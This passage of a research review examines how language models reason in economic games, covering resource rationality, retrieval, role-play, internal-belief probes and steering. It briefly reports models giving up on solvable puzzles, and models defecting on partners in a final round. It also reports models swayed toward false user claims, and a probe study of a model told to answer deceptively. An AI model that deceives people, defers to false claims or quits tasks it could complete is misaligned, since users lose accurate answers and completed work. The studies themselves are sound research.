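resource rationality = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

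The resource-rational strategy is the one with the highest value among those that the agent's brain can carry out.

In the two-type game, an agent could play A without reading the history, which wins 60% of rounds on average. It could also apply Bayes' rule to the first five rounds and play a best response in the sixth, which wins about 65% of the time. So the calculation adds 0.05 points before any deduction for the effort of calculating. The agent should calculate if the deduction is 0.02 points (leaving 0.63, against 0.60 for playing A), but should play A if it is 0.08 (leaving 0.57). With ten times the stakes, the calculation adds 0.5 points, and the agent should do it with either deduction. After only one round of history, the calculation adds nothing at any stakes, because A is at least as good as B whatever the opponent played.

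If this is how a model works, its errors should shrink when it can think more, and it should put its effort where thinking helps most. People seem to do this in online chess. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, the time players spend on a move reflects how much they gain by thinking and how much they lose by using up time.

The first prediction often holds for language models, as it did when reasoning and code made their updating nearly exact. According to DeepSeek's figures, cited in *Exstill* (2026), raising the V4.1-Flash model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, while the model wrote about 2.5 times as much. In *DyCon* (2026), cutting reasoning short lowered accuracy a lot on competition mathematics but much less on school arithmetic, where there was less to gain from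 thinking.

But extra thinking doesn't always help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), raising the effort setting made no significant difference on two of its tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, and slow thinking seemed to do harm on more complex questions. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive spatial puzzles, more effort helped only some models. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare the computation of different models, since a better-trained network may need fewer tokens.

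### Retrieval

The prisoner's dilemma appears often in textbooks, exam answers and online walkthroughs, so a model trained on them could return a standard answer without using the payoffs in its prompt. Suppose the reward for defecting against a cooperator fell from 5 points to 2, below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. A model that calculates its answer would take this change into account, but a model that recognises the game from its description would play as before. Rewording the prompt could also change the second model's answer, even if the payoffs stayed the same.

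Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retrieval in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Teo combined six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five sampling temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, three descriptions of the game, and versions with and without instruction tuning, for a total of 360 settings.

The models played a public goods game, in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. A player who cares only about their own tokens should contribute nothing. In the human data that Teo used, people started by contributing about half their tokens and then contributed about 0.9 tokens less each round. The models' average contributions instead rose slightly at every model size.

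Teo also told the models the other players' average contribution and asked for a response. For each extra token the others gave, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. The largest model also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keep to it whatever happens.

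The best evidence for this is that the models did not defect in the last round. Their contributions also stayed flat across rounds, but this is weaker evidence because they played in groups of identical agents. A conditional cooperator whose partners keep contributing has no reason to contribute less, even if it updates its beliefs carefully.

The evidence that larger models play at a higher level is also weak in the beauty contest, where Teo had to set aside two of the six sizes. The other four were in the predicted order at three of the five temperatures, but four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. One of the two excluded models was the largest, which guessed 44.44 at every temperature with almost no variation. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, and it doesn't match any level that starts from 50. Such a fixed answer looks like retrieval, though the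 model may have started its reasoning from 100.

Some stronger models do defect at the end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9 of a prisoner's dilemma, then switched to writing about strategy and defection in round 10, the last round, and exploited their partners. Other models either cooperated or defected in every round. The Gemini result doesn't rule out retrieval, since textbooks also explain what to do in the last round.

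### Teo's four tests

A month before the Qwen experiment, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, had set out a general argument for retrieval:

human choice = standard solution + δ

model's choice = standard solution, if the game is well known

Here δ is the systematic error people make because they can't do the full calculation and use shortcuts instead. A model that copies a worked-out solution isn't subject to the limit that produces δ. Teo argues that prompting the model to be loss-averse or fair-minded proves nothing, because it can retrieve examples of that behavior too. Teo accepts that reasoning models do calculate, but argues that they are limited by compute and context length, whereas people are limited by working memory, emotion and time pressure. If so, a reasoning model's errors should depend on its compute budget and not on its opponent.

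Teo proposes four ways to recognise human-like errors:

- The errors depend on features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable, at the usual 5% level of significance.
- They are skewed in the direction that a particular mechanism predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 in size. Loss aversion, for example, should skew them to the left when the game is about gains and to the right when it is about losses.
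- In repeated games, a person's choice depends on their previous choice even after accounting for the state of the game. A model's choice should not.
- Human errors stay stable across at least five rewordings of the same game, with a standard deviation below 20% of the mean. Retrieved answers should vary more.

Teo proposed these tests before running them, and earlier results are mixed. GPT-4o mini's guesses in the beauty contest changed by a whole level when researchers swapped in synonyms, which fits the prediction about rewording. But Gemma tended to keep answers it could see in its prompt, which makes it doubtful that models are unaffected by their previous choices. The rewording test also has a problem, because Teo lists sensitivity to framing among the things that δ might contain. If people's errors depend on wording, they may not be stable across rewordings either.

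A more serious difficulty is that models often don't play the standard solution to well-known games, so whatever they may be retrieving in those cases isn't the textbook answer. In one result from Teo's own review, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the standard solution is to defect. Qwen's contributions to the public pot are another example.

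Retrieval also can't explain success in a game that is absent from the training data. Most of the models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested could find best responses in a payoff table invented for the experiment. Teo expects models to calculate in such cases and to make errors unlike people's. He wants researchers to search the major public training datasets for the new game before they test models on it, so that no one can explain away the results afterwards.

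### Role-play

The models' generosity is easier to explain if they are playing a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots this way in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). The people who wrote a model's training text had different goals and abilities, so the model can predict the text better if it can infer what kind of person is writing and what that person would do next. Instruction tuning then makes a helpful assistant the default character, and a prompt can replace it with another.

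If the model is playing a role, a choice that loses points may not be a mistake, because the character may not care much about points. Changing the character should change the choice, even when the payoffs and the thinking time stay the same. More thinking should make the model better at playing the character, which won't raise its score if the character is a nervous beginner.

Teo's Qwen results give some support to the role-play explanation. Instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round than base versions, and no other setting affected first-round contributions as much. Both versions learned from the same textbooks, so retrieving solutions can't fully explain the difference, although tuning may also change what a model retrieves. Describing the game as cooperative or competitive made no difference on average. Larger models contributed less under the competitive description,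 as a competitive character would, but smaller ones contributed more, possibly because they didn't understand the role.

GPT-4o's depth also appeared to change when its prompt assigned it female traits, which also fits role-play. The casino personas are poor evidence because their prompts specified how much risk the model should take.

However, it is too easy to explain an error as role-play after the fact, because someone can think of a character who would make almost any mistake. The explanation is testable only if a researcher names the character in advance and predicts what it will do.

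### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated two jobs that most tasks combine. A player has four buttons. The biased button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button in each of 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. The presses earn nothing, so their only value is the information they give.

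Each red multiplies the odds for the pressed button by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Two reds raise a button's probability from 25% to 52%, and a green then lowers it to 18%. The best policy is to press the most probable available button, and to name the most probable button at the end. This policy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

To find out where players fell short of the best policy, the researchers kept each player's presses but replaced the final answer with the Bayesian one. The difference between the best policy and this hybrid measures the loss from poor presses, and the difference between the hybrid and the real player measures the loss from poor conclusions.

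| Player | Lost through presses | Lost through conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and reasoning models had similar success rates but opposite weaknesses. In the eight models tested at both low and high effort, raising the effort cut the loss from conclusions by 10.9 points but the loss from presses by only 3.0 points.

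Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of each player's choices with four groups of variables:

- Memory (β) is how the player weighs old evidence against new. With β = 0, all rounds count equally. With β = 0.5, evidence from three rounds ago counts for exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its full weight. A negative β means that early evidence dominates.
- Strategy is how strongly the player's beliefs determine its choices, much like λ in quantal response.
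- Choice bias covers a liking for particular buttons and a tendency to repeat the last press.
- Occlusion awareness is how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

High effort brought memory closer to perfect and made final answers follow beliefs more closely, but only partly reduced the preference for particular buttons. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to button A around round 11. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A at high effort but stayed with C at low effort.

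The improvement in conclusions is what we would expect if the errors came from limited computation. Models with extended reasoning also gained about 40 points between the shortest and longest games, while models restricted to a single token gained about 3 and so could hardly use the extra evidence.

A shortage of computation explains the poor button presses less well. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b spent roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet its evidence gathering improved less than its final answers. The reasoning models could name the most probable button when asked, but they often didn't press it. They may have retrieved a rule such as "try every option", which is good advice in many similar tasks, but the experiment didn't test this.

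Centaur, a family of models fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments, didn't use the human strategy either and performed near chance. This counts against the idea that imitating people is enough to reproduce how they decide.

### Effort on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) started a public argument about whether models spend their effort sensibly. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

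In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy approached zero. On still larger puzzles they wrote less, although most were well below their token limits. Trace length fell most in o3-mini and less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what models can gain from more thinking.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the experiment. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, so models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. At ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution with 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. One model had written that it would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen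 asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the tested models were highly accurate and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the disputed puzzle sizes but kept their conclusion. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs only 255 moves, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. They had not run out of output space, and abbreviating the answer would not explain a wrong move.

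Random slips adding up over more moves don't explain the failures well either. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. A model that gets through 31 moves 95% of the time would get through the 255 moves needed for eight disks about two thirds of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. The error rate per move must therefore have risen as disks were added.

Lawsen's program test is less decisive than it looks, because the same few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a model could retrieve them, since they are probably common in the training data. Retrieval may also explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves in some Hanoi puzzles but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

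The fall in effort is consistent with resource rationality. An agent with limited computation should stop working on a puzzle when more thinking has almost no chance of solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. Stopping would be sensible only if they were right. A model that gives up on a puzzle it could have solved has made a different kind of mistake by misjudging its own ability.

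All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show both patterns. In *GIM* (2026), a broad test of reasoning, token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty across the models tested. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), some models stopped sooner on harder problems. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's average token use fell from 101,700 at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 79,100 to 54,800.

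Models can also be slow to detect that an attempt is failing. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Opus 4.6 translated a logic textbook into computer-checkable form, and its typical failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its typical successful one. A better test of resource rationality would keep the puzzle the same and change the reward for solving it or the price of a token.

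### Different models and mixed causes

Limited computation is the most likely cause of calculation errors when models must answer immediately, because the same models do much better when they can write out the steps. Retrieval fits the errors of small models without extended reasoning, such as Qwen 2.5, and probably explains some errors that stronger models make on variants of famous problems. It doesn't explain well how reasoning models handle newly invented games. Role-play is most plausible for instruction-tuned models when the prompt suggests a character, or when the default assistant would be too polite or honest to take the points available in a game.

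Limited computation, retrieval and role-play can combine in a single answer. Recalling a standard solution takes almost no computation, so a resource-rational agent should often do it and calculate only when the stakes justify the effort. A model playing a character can also take its goal from the character and use retrieval or calculation to pursue it. For example, o3 might recall that people rarely reason beyond two levels and then calculate a good strategy against them.

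It is still unclear why GPT-4o-mini rarely bluffed when the prompt told the original story. It bluffed at close to the best rate when the prompt gave only the payoffs, so limited computation is an unlikely explanation. The model may have been playing an honest assistant and avoided bluffing because of the word "bluff", or it may have retrieved a stock response to the story. A researcher could test this by keeping the story and telling the model to play a ruthless gambler. If it still rarely bluffed, retrieval would be the better explanation.

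## Beliefs inside the model and their effect on its actions

The reasoning models in the four-button game could name the most probable button but often pressed a different one. Researchers call this kind of failure a belief-action gap. One way to measure it is

belief-action gap = expected payoff of the best action − expected payoff of the action taken

Both expected payoffs use the agent's own belief, whether or not that belief is true. In the two-type game, an agent that gives type S a probability of 0.57 should expect 0.63 points from A and 0.37 from B. If it plays B, its gap is 0.26 points. An agent that is wrongly certain of type T and plays B has a gap of zero, because B is the best action given its belief.

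The size of the gap also depends on whether the formula uses the agent's stated belief or its internal belief. Researchers read internal beliefs with probes and try to change them by steering.

### How probes and steering work

While a language model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. Sobotka and colleagues trained a probe to read an opponent's strategy from these vectors as follows:

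1. They generated 4,000 matrix games with random payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history. In each game they drew the opponent's probability of playing A at random and kept a record of it.
2. They gave each game to the model, asked for its next move, and saved the vector from an intermediate layer at the last token before the answer.
3. On 65% of the games, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the opponent's strategy from the vector.
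4. They used another 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested the probe on the remaining 20%.

A probe for the opponent's type works in the same way:

score = w · h + b

probability of type S = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

Here h is the vector, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. Suppose h has only two numbers, both 0.6, and the probe has learned w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0. The score is 0.3, so the probe outputs a belief of 0.57.

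The formula is deliberately simple. A more powerful classifier could find the opponent's moves in the vector and work out the type itself, so researchers would learn what the classifier can infer instead of what the model has inferred. As a check, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw payoffs and moves. It was nearly as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting. But it stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the network must have done some of the computation needed to identify them.

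To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to the vector and let the network continue from there. In the example, subtracting 1.5 times the weights changes the vector to (−0.9, 1.35) and the probe's reading to 0.17. That is below the threshold of 0.25, so an agent that used this information would switch from A to B. Subtracting the probe's weights always lowers its reading, so only a change in the action would be evidence that the model uses the information.

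### When a representation counts as a belief

Paying a language model won't motivate it to report its honest probabilities, as it can with a person. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore recommend looking inside the network, which researchers can read and edit far more easily than a brain. They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

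The first condition is accuracy on questions that the model should be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, though. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were right about more than 80% of simple factual sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

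Coherence requires that a belief and its negation don't both get a high probability, that rewording a sentence makes no difference, and that the same method works on combinations of sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a property like "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent as truth.

Uniformity means that one way of reading beliefs works across subjects. This requirement is partly practical, because training a probe requires known answers. If every subject needed its own probe, nobody could use probes to find out what a model believes about an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that models fall short of uniformity. Other researchers found that the direction in the network corresponding to truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

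The last condition is use, meaning that the model must rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. For example, if researchers weaken the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Use is hard to test in general because it depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both need to represent the truth, but they use it differently.

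Sobotka and colleagues define internal beliefs by accuracy alone. They can do this because a game has a definite hidden fact to check against, which many ordinary questions lack. They examined coherence and use separately. Because they trained a different probe for each game and each hidden fact, their results provide no evidence of uniformity.

### Internal beliefs in three games

Besides the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues used a form of poker and a word game. In the poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. The models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

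The researchers compared the probes with the models' stated beliefs about five hidden facts. The probes were more accurate on four: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' statements were more accurate on the fifth, the secret word. An ordinary probe wasn't practical for the secret word because the candidate words changed from game to game, so the researchers instead compared the network's activity with its internal representation of each word.

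This comparison favours the probes somewhat. A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the model has to state its belief without any practice. Some of the difference may therefore come from the model's not knowing how to express what it has inferred. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were allowed to reason in writing first, stated much more accurate beliefs in most of the tests. (Both are closed models, so the researchers couldn't probe them.)

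Probe accuracy fell when a model had to chain several inferences. In the simplest version, the prompt gave the probability that each type of opponent would play A, and probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. In the next version, the probabilities also depended on whether a round was red or blue, and accuracy dropped below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each type would play. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

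The drop in the red and blue version seems to come from the open models failing to combine the evidence in time, rather than from poor evidence. In that version's sample prompt, one type plays A in red rounds with probability 0.82 and the other with probability 0.05, so a single A in a red round multiplies the odds by more than 16. In the sample prompt for the simplest version, an A changes the odds by a factor of only 2.25. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better with the colours than without them. A more flexible probe showed the same decline as the linear probe, which makes it less likely that the linear probe missed information the models had.

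Choosing a good action did not require knowing the opponent's type. In a related experiment where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest version, and Qwen3 86%. Both did better in that version than in the easier ones, even though the opponent's type was hardest to read there. The models may have chosen their actions directly from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs. If so, they didn't need the belief about the opponent's type that a probe was meant to detect.

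The models' internal beliefs also became less coherent as games went on. The coherence coefficient, which measures the correlation between changes in belief and the changes Bayes' rule requires, fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first but later too small. The coherence of GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated beliefs declined more slowly.

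Part of this decline may be harmless. After ten As in a row in the two-type game, the odds for type S are 1,024 to 1. An agent whose belief has stopped rising at 0.99 would score badly on the coefficient but still choose the right action. The decline matters more when the evidence is still mixed. Models may also give too little weight to the middle of a game. In round 15, a probe learned to decode the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activity much faster than the moves in between.

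### The cost of the belief-action gap

To measure the gap in the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by playing a best response to its own internal belief. It would have earned more in about 95% of games. This percentage overstates the gap because the comparison uses the probability the model gives each action, so a model that chose the better action with a probability of 0.99 would still count as able to earn more. But the conclusion held when the researchers used only the model's most likely action.

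The size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%, Llama's own play scored 34.4%, while best responses to its internal beliefs would have scored about 97.5%. The beliefs didn't have to be very precise for this, since a choice between two actions depends only on which side of a threshold the belief falls on.

The bias towards the letter A explains some of the loss. When A was the best response to Llama's internal belief, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, it gave B a much lower probability, which varied widely from game to game. A newer model without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini, favoured B instead, while the reasoning models had mostly lost the bias.

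GPT-5.4 mini also had a much smaller gap in simple games. A best response to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. The older models' gap is therefore poor evidence about newer models in very simple games, but a gap may well return in harder ones.

Sobotka and colleagues also put the probe's reading in the prompt, so that the model no longer had to estimate the opponent's strategy. This changed its choices a lot and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. Even when the model knows how the opponent plays, it still has to combine that knowledge with the payoffs before it answers with a single letter.

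Finally, they used the probes' weights to steer the models. In the matrix games, they steered the model towards believing that its opponent had a different strategy, then compared its choices with those it made when it really faced such an opponent. Steering brought the two sets of choices closer together in around 70% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if it had no effect. In poker, they steered towards a belief that the opponent held a higher card, but gpt-oss stayed at about 50%. Steering also had no clear effect in The Chameleon, probably because the method for reading the secret word already worked poorly.

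### Competing answers to factual questions

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, give beliefs a much larger role. They test language models for one of several proposed indicators of consciousness, which requires an agent to act on its beliefs and update them by monitoring itself. They stress that a model could meet this indicator without being conscious.

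They asked models factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, often after a false claim that it is New York. The models reasoned briefly in writing and then gave a final answer. Meanwhile, the researchers measured how strongly the network represented each of the two cities. They copied the vector from one layer and one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the last token of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the vector. The belief dominance of Paris is the share of vectors in which it is present:

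belief dominance = vectors that decode to the answer ÷ vectors examined

They looked only at the layers with the clearest signal, and only at points where at least one of the two answers appeared. The table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one. A negative number means the false answer dominated.

| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
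|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| The false claim alone | −0.35 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| The claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| The claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

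The reliable source moved all three models further than the unreliable one, as it should. But the difference was small in Llama and Qwen3, and a claim with no source had nearly as much influence as one from an encyclopaedia.

The difference in dominance predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning. In 64% of the cases where a model rejected the false claim, the false answer had still been strongly present during its reasoning, though the final output probabilities showed no sign of it.

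To test for a causal effect, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a vector that contained the answer the model had not chosen and added it to the network's activity at every tenth token of the reasoning. They also did this in a second task, in which the model had to identify what a pronoun referred to. Across the two tasks, the intervention moved Gemma and Llama towards the intended answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

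A move in the intended direction was often too small to change the answer. A slightly stronger intervention changed the final answer in 28% of cases. Random noise of the same size changed it in 4.6%, and a vector unrelated to either answer changed it in 6.5%, so the content of the vector mattered. When the researchers made the model repeat its original reasoning word for word, the answer still changed 19% of the time, so the intervention didn't work only by altering the model's written reasoning.

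In another experiment, the researchers strengthened both answers at once in cases where Llama had originally given the true one. The final answer changed in 10.3% of cases with a prompt to trust the user, but in only 1.4% with a prompt to trust the model's own knowledge. The researchers suggest that the model detects a conflict between its beliefs and falls back on its instructions. A simpler explanation is that the instruction to trust the user had already brought the model closer to changing its answer, so the same intervention was more likely to change it.

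The models could also predict their own belief dominance to some extent. The researchers showed them 30 questions, each with a label from 1 to 3 that the prompt described as the activation of the model's "brain", and asked them to predict the labels of new questions. Gemma and Llama predicted 42% to 54% of the labels correctly on the factual questions, compared with 33% for guessing. Each was better at predicting its own labels than the other model's. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's network, Gemma gave the highest label for that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%. However, the injection adds the content of the false answer to the network, and Gemma may have based its labels only on that content, so the result is weak evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's beliefs.

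### Why the two studies give different impressions

Sobotka and colleagues describe the influence of internal beliefs on actions as weak, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive the choice of action. Their steering results are more similar than these descriptions suggest. Both groups mainly measured how often steering had an effect in the right direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was about 70% in the matrix games and 67% to 85% on the questions. This is good evidence that the representations affect actions, but other factors could also have a large influence.

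The remaining differences probably come partly from the tasks. A model that represents New York as the capital of France only has to write "New York" to act on that belief. If a model believes an opponent will play A, its best action depends on the payoffs, so it has more chances to make a mistake in going from belief to action.

The two groups also mean different things by belief. Sobotka and colleagues look for an accurate estimate of a hidden fact, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues look for a concept that the input activates in the network, whether or not the model takes it to be true. "Not New York" therefore still counts as a representation of New York, although such cases were rare. By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the representations in the games do well on accuracy but may fail on use, where those in the factual task do better. It is less clear that the representations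 in the factual task amount to judgements that something is true, since strengthening the one for New York may partly just make the model more likely to produce the words "New York".

The interventions differed too. Sobotka and colleagues intervened once to influence a single letter, using weights they had trained to predict a hidden fact. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened repeatedly throughout the reasoning, using vectors the model itself had produced. The second method is very likely stronger. Running it on a matrix game with written reasoning would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method and how much from the task.

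### Information that the model may not use

A probe can be accurate even if later layers don't use the information it finds, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The information might also be a by-product of something else that the model does use.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true in Gemma 2 9B when the prompt tells the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into thousands of features, then compared the 100 that counted most for the probe with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features were in both groups.

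Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Repeating the test on resampled data gave a smaller difference, 10.5% against 5.9%, but in the same direction each time. Most of what the probe used had little effect on the model's answers.

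If steering along a probe's weights barely changes a model's actions, the actions may not depend on the model's belief, or the weights may point in a direction that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how the second can happen. By chance, a direction that the model doesn't use will correlate slightly with the hidden fact, and a probe trained without a penalty on large weights can rely on such directions, so that it predicts well but steers badly. The paper recommends choosing the size of the penalty by how well steering works. Sobotka and colleagues chose theirs by how well the probe predicted, so their steering results may understate how much the models' beliefs affect their actions.

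Sobotka and colleagues reply that this does not count against the belief-action gap as they define it. Every part of the network begins by applying a linear formula to the vector, so information that a linear probe can read is also available to the network. If the model holds an accurate estimate in this form and still plays badly, it has failed to use that estimate. They add that the payoff comparison involves no steering, and that the gap also appears with the models' stated beliefs.

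The reply works for the loss of points but less well for calling the estimate a belief, because a representation that the model never used would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition. In that case, Sobotka and colleagues would have found a gap between the model's information and its actions. The model would have failed to form a usable belief rather than ignored one, and that might need a different remedy.

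Steering answers the objection only when it succeeds. If a push towards a particular belief changes the action in the expected way, and random or unrelated pushes of the same size don't, then the model uses something in the representation. The factual task meets this test, since steering changed 28% of answers and noise changed about 5%. A failed attempt, like the one with gpt-oss in poker, doesn't show whether the model uses the representation.

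### Beliefs and actions after reasoning

Most of these experiments measured a belief at a single point or averaged it over a whole answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions before and after reasoning. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step. The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's position as represented in the network, and inferred how much the agent valued each position from its moves.

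Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27 on the scale of those inferred values, even though the probes showed a less clear picture of the grid afterwards. Before reasoning, the probes identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time and came within one step of it 96% of the time. After reasoning, these figures fell to 13% and 61%. By then the network may have needed to represent its chosen move more than its position.

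The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before it reasoned and 45% afterwards. Guessing among four directions would predict 25%. An agent will look inconsistent if researchers misjudge its values, so part of the improvement may only mean that they could infer those values better after it had reasoned. A few individual cases avoid this problem, including three in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

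Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent by editing the network's activity during reasoning, but this gave them only limited control over its moves. When they instead replaced the agent's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its move usually followed the new text.

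## Prompts that make an agent write down its beliefs

An agent's actions tend to follow its written reasoning, so some scaffolds have the agent write down a belief before it acts, or write one for it.

These scaffolds differ in how the belief is inferred. The model can draw its own conclusion about an opponent and write it down, it can apply an updating rule from the prompt, or ordinary code can calculate the belief and leave the model only the choice of action. A higher score could therefore mean that the belief is more accurate, that the model is using it better, or that the extra text changed the model's behaviour for some other reason.

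### Predicting the opponent first

In an experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4, by now a very old model, failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. Each player earned 10 points when both chose that player's favourite option, 7 when both chose the other's favourite, and nothing when they chose differently. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds. Following the alternation from the start would earn 85.

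When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5, or from round 3 as an outside observer of the same game. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it began alternating in round 5. If it stuck to its favourite option until then, the change raised its total from 50 points to 71.

GPT-4 did the inference in both versions. In the original version it had to answer with a single token, so any prediction had to happen inside the network. The new prompt had GPT-4 write its prediction before choosing, so the choice could depend on what it had written. But the prompt also asked GPT-4 to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes. Akata and colleagues report no comparison with an equal amount of writing about something else, so some of the benefit may have come from reasoning in general rather than from the prediction.

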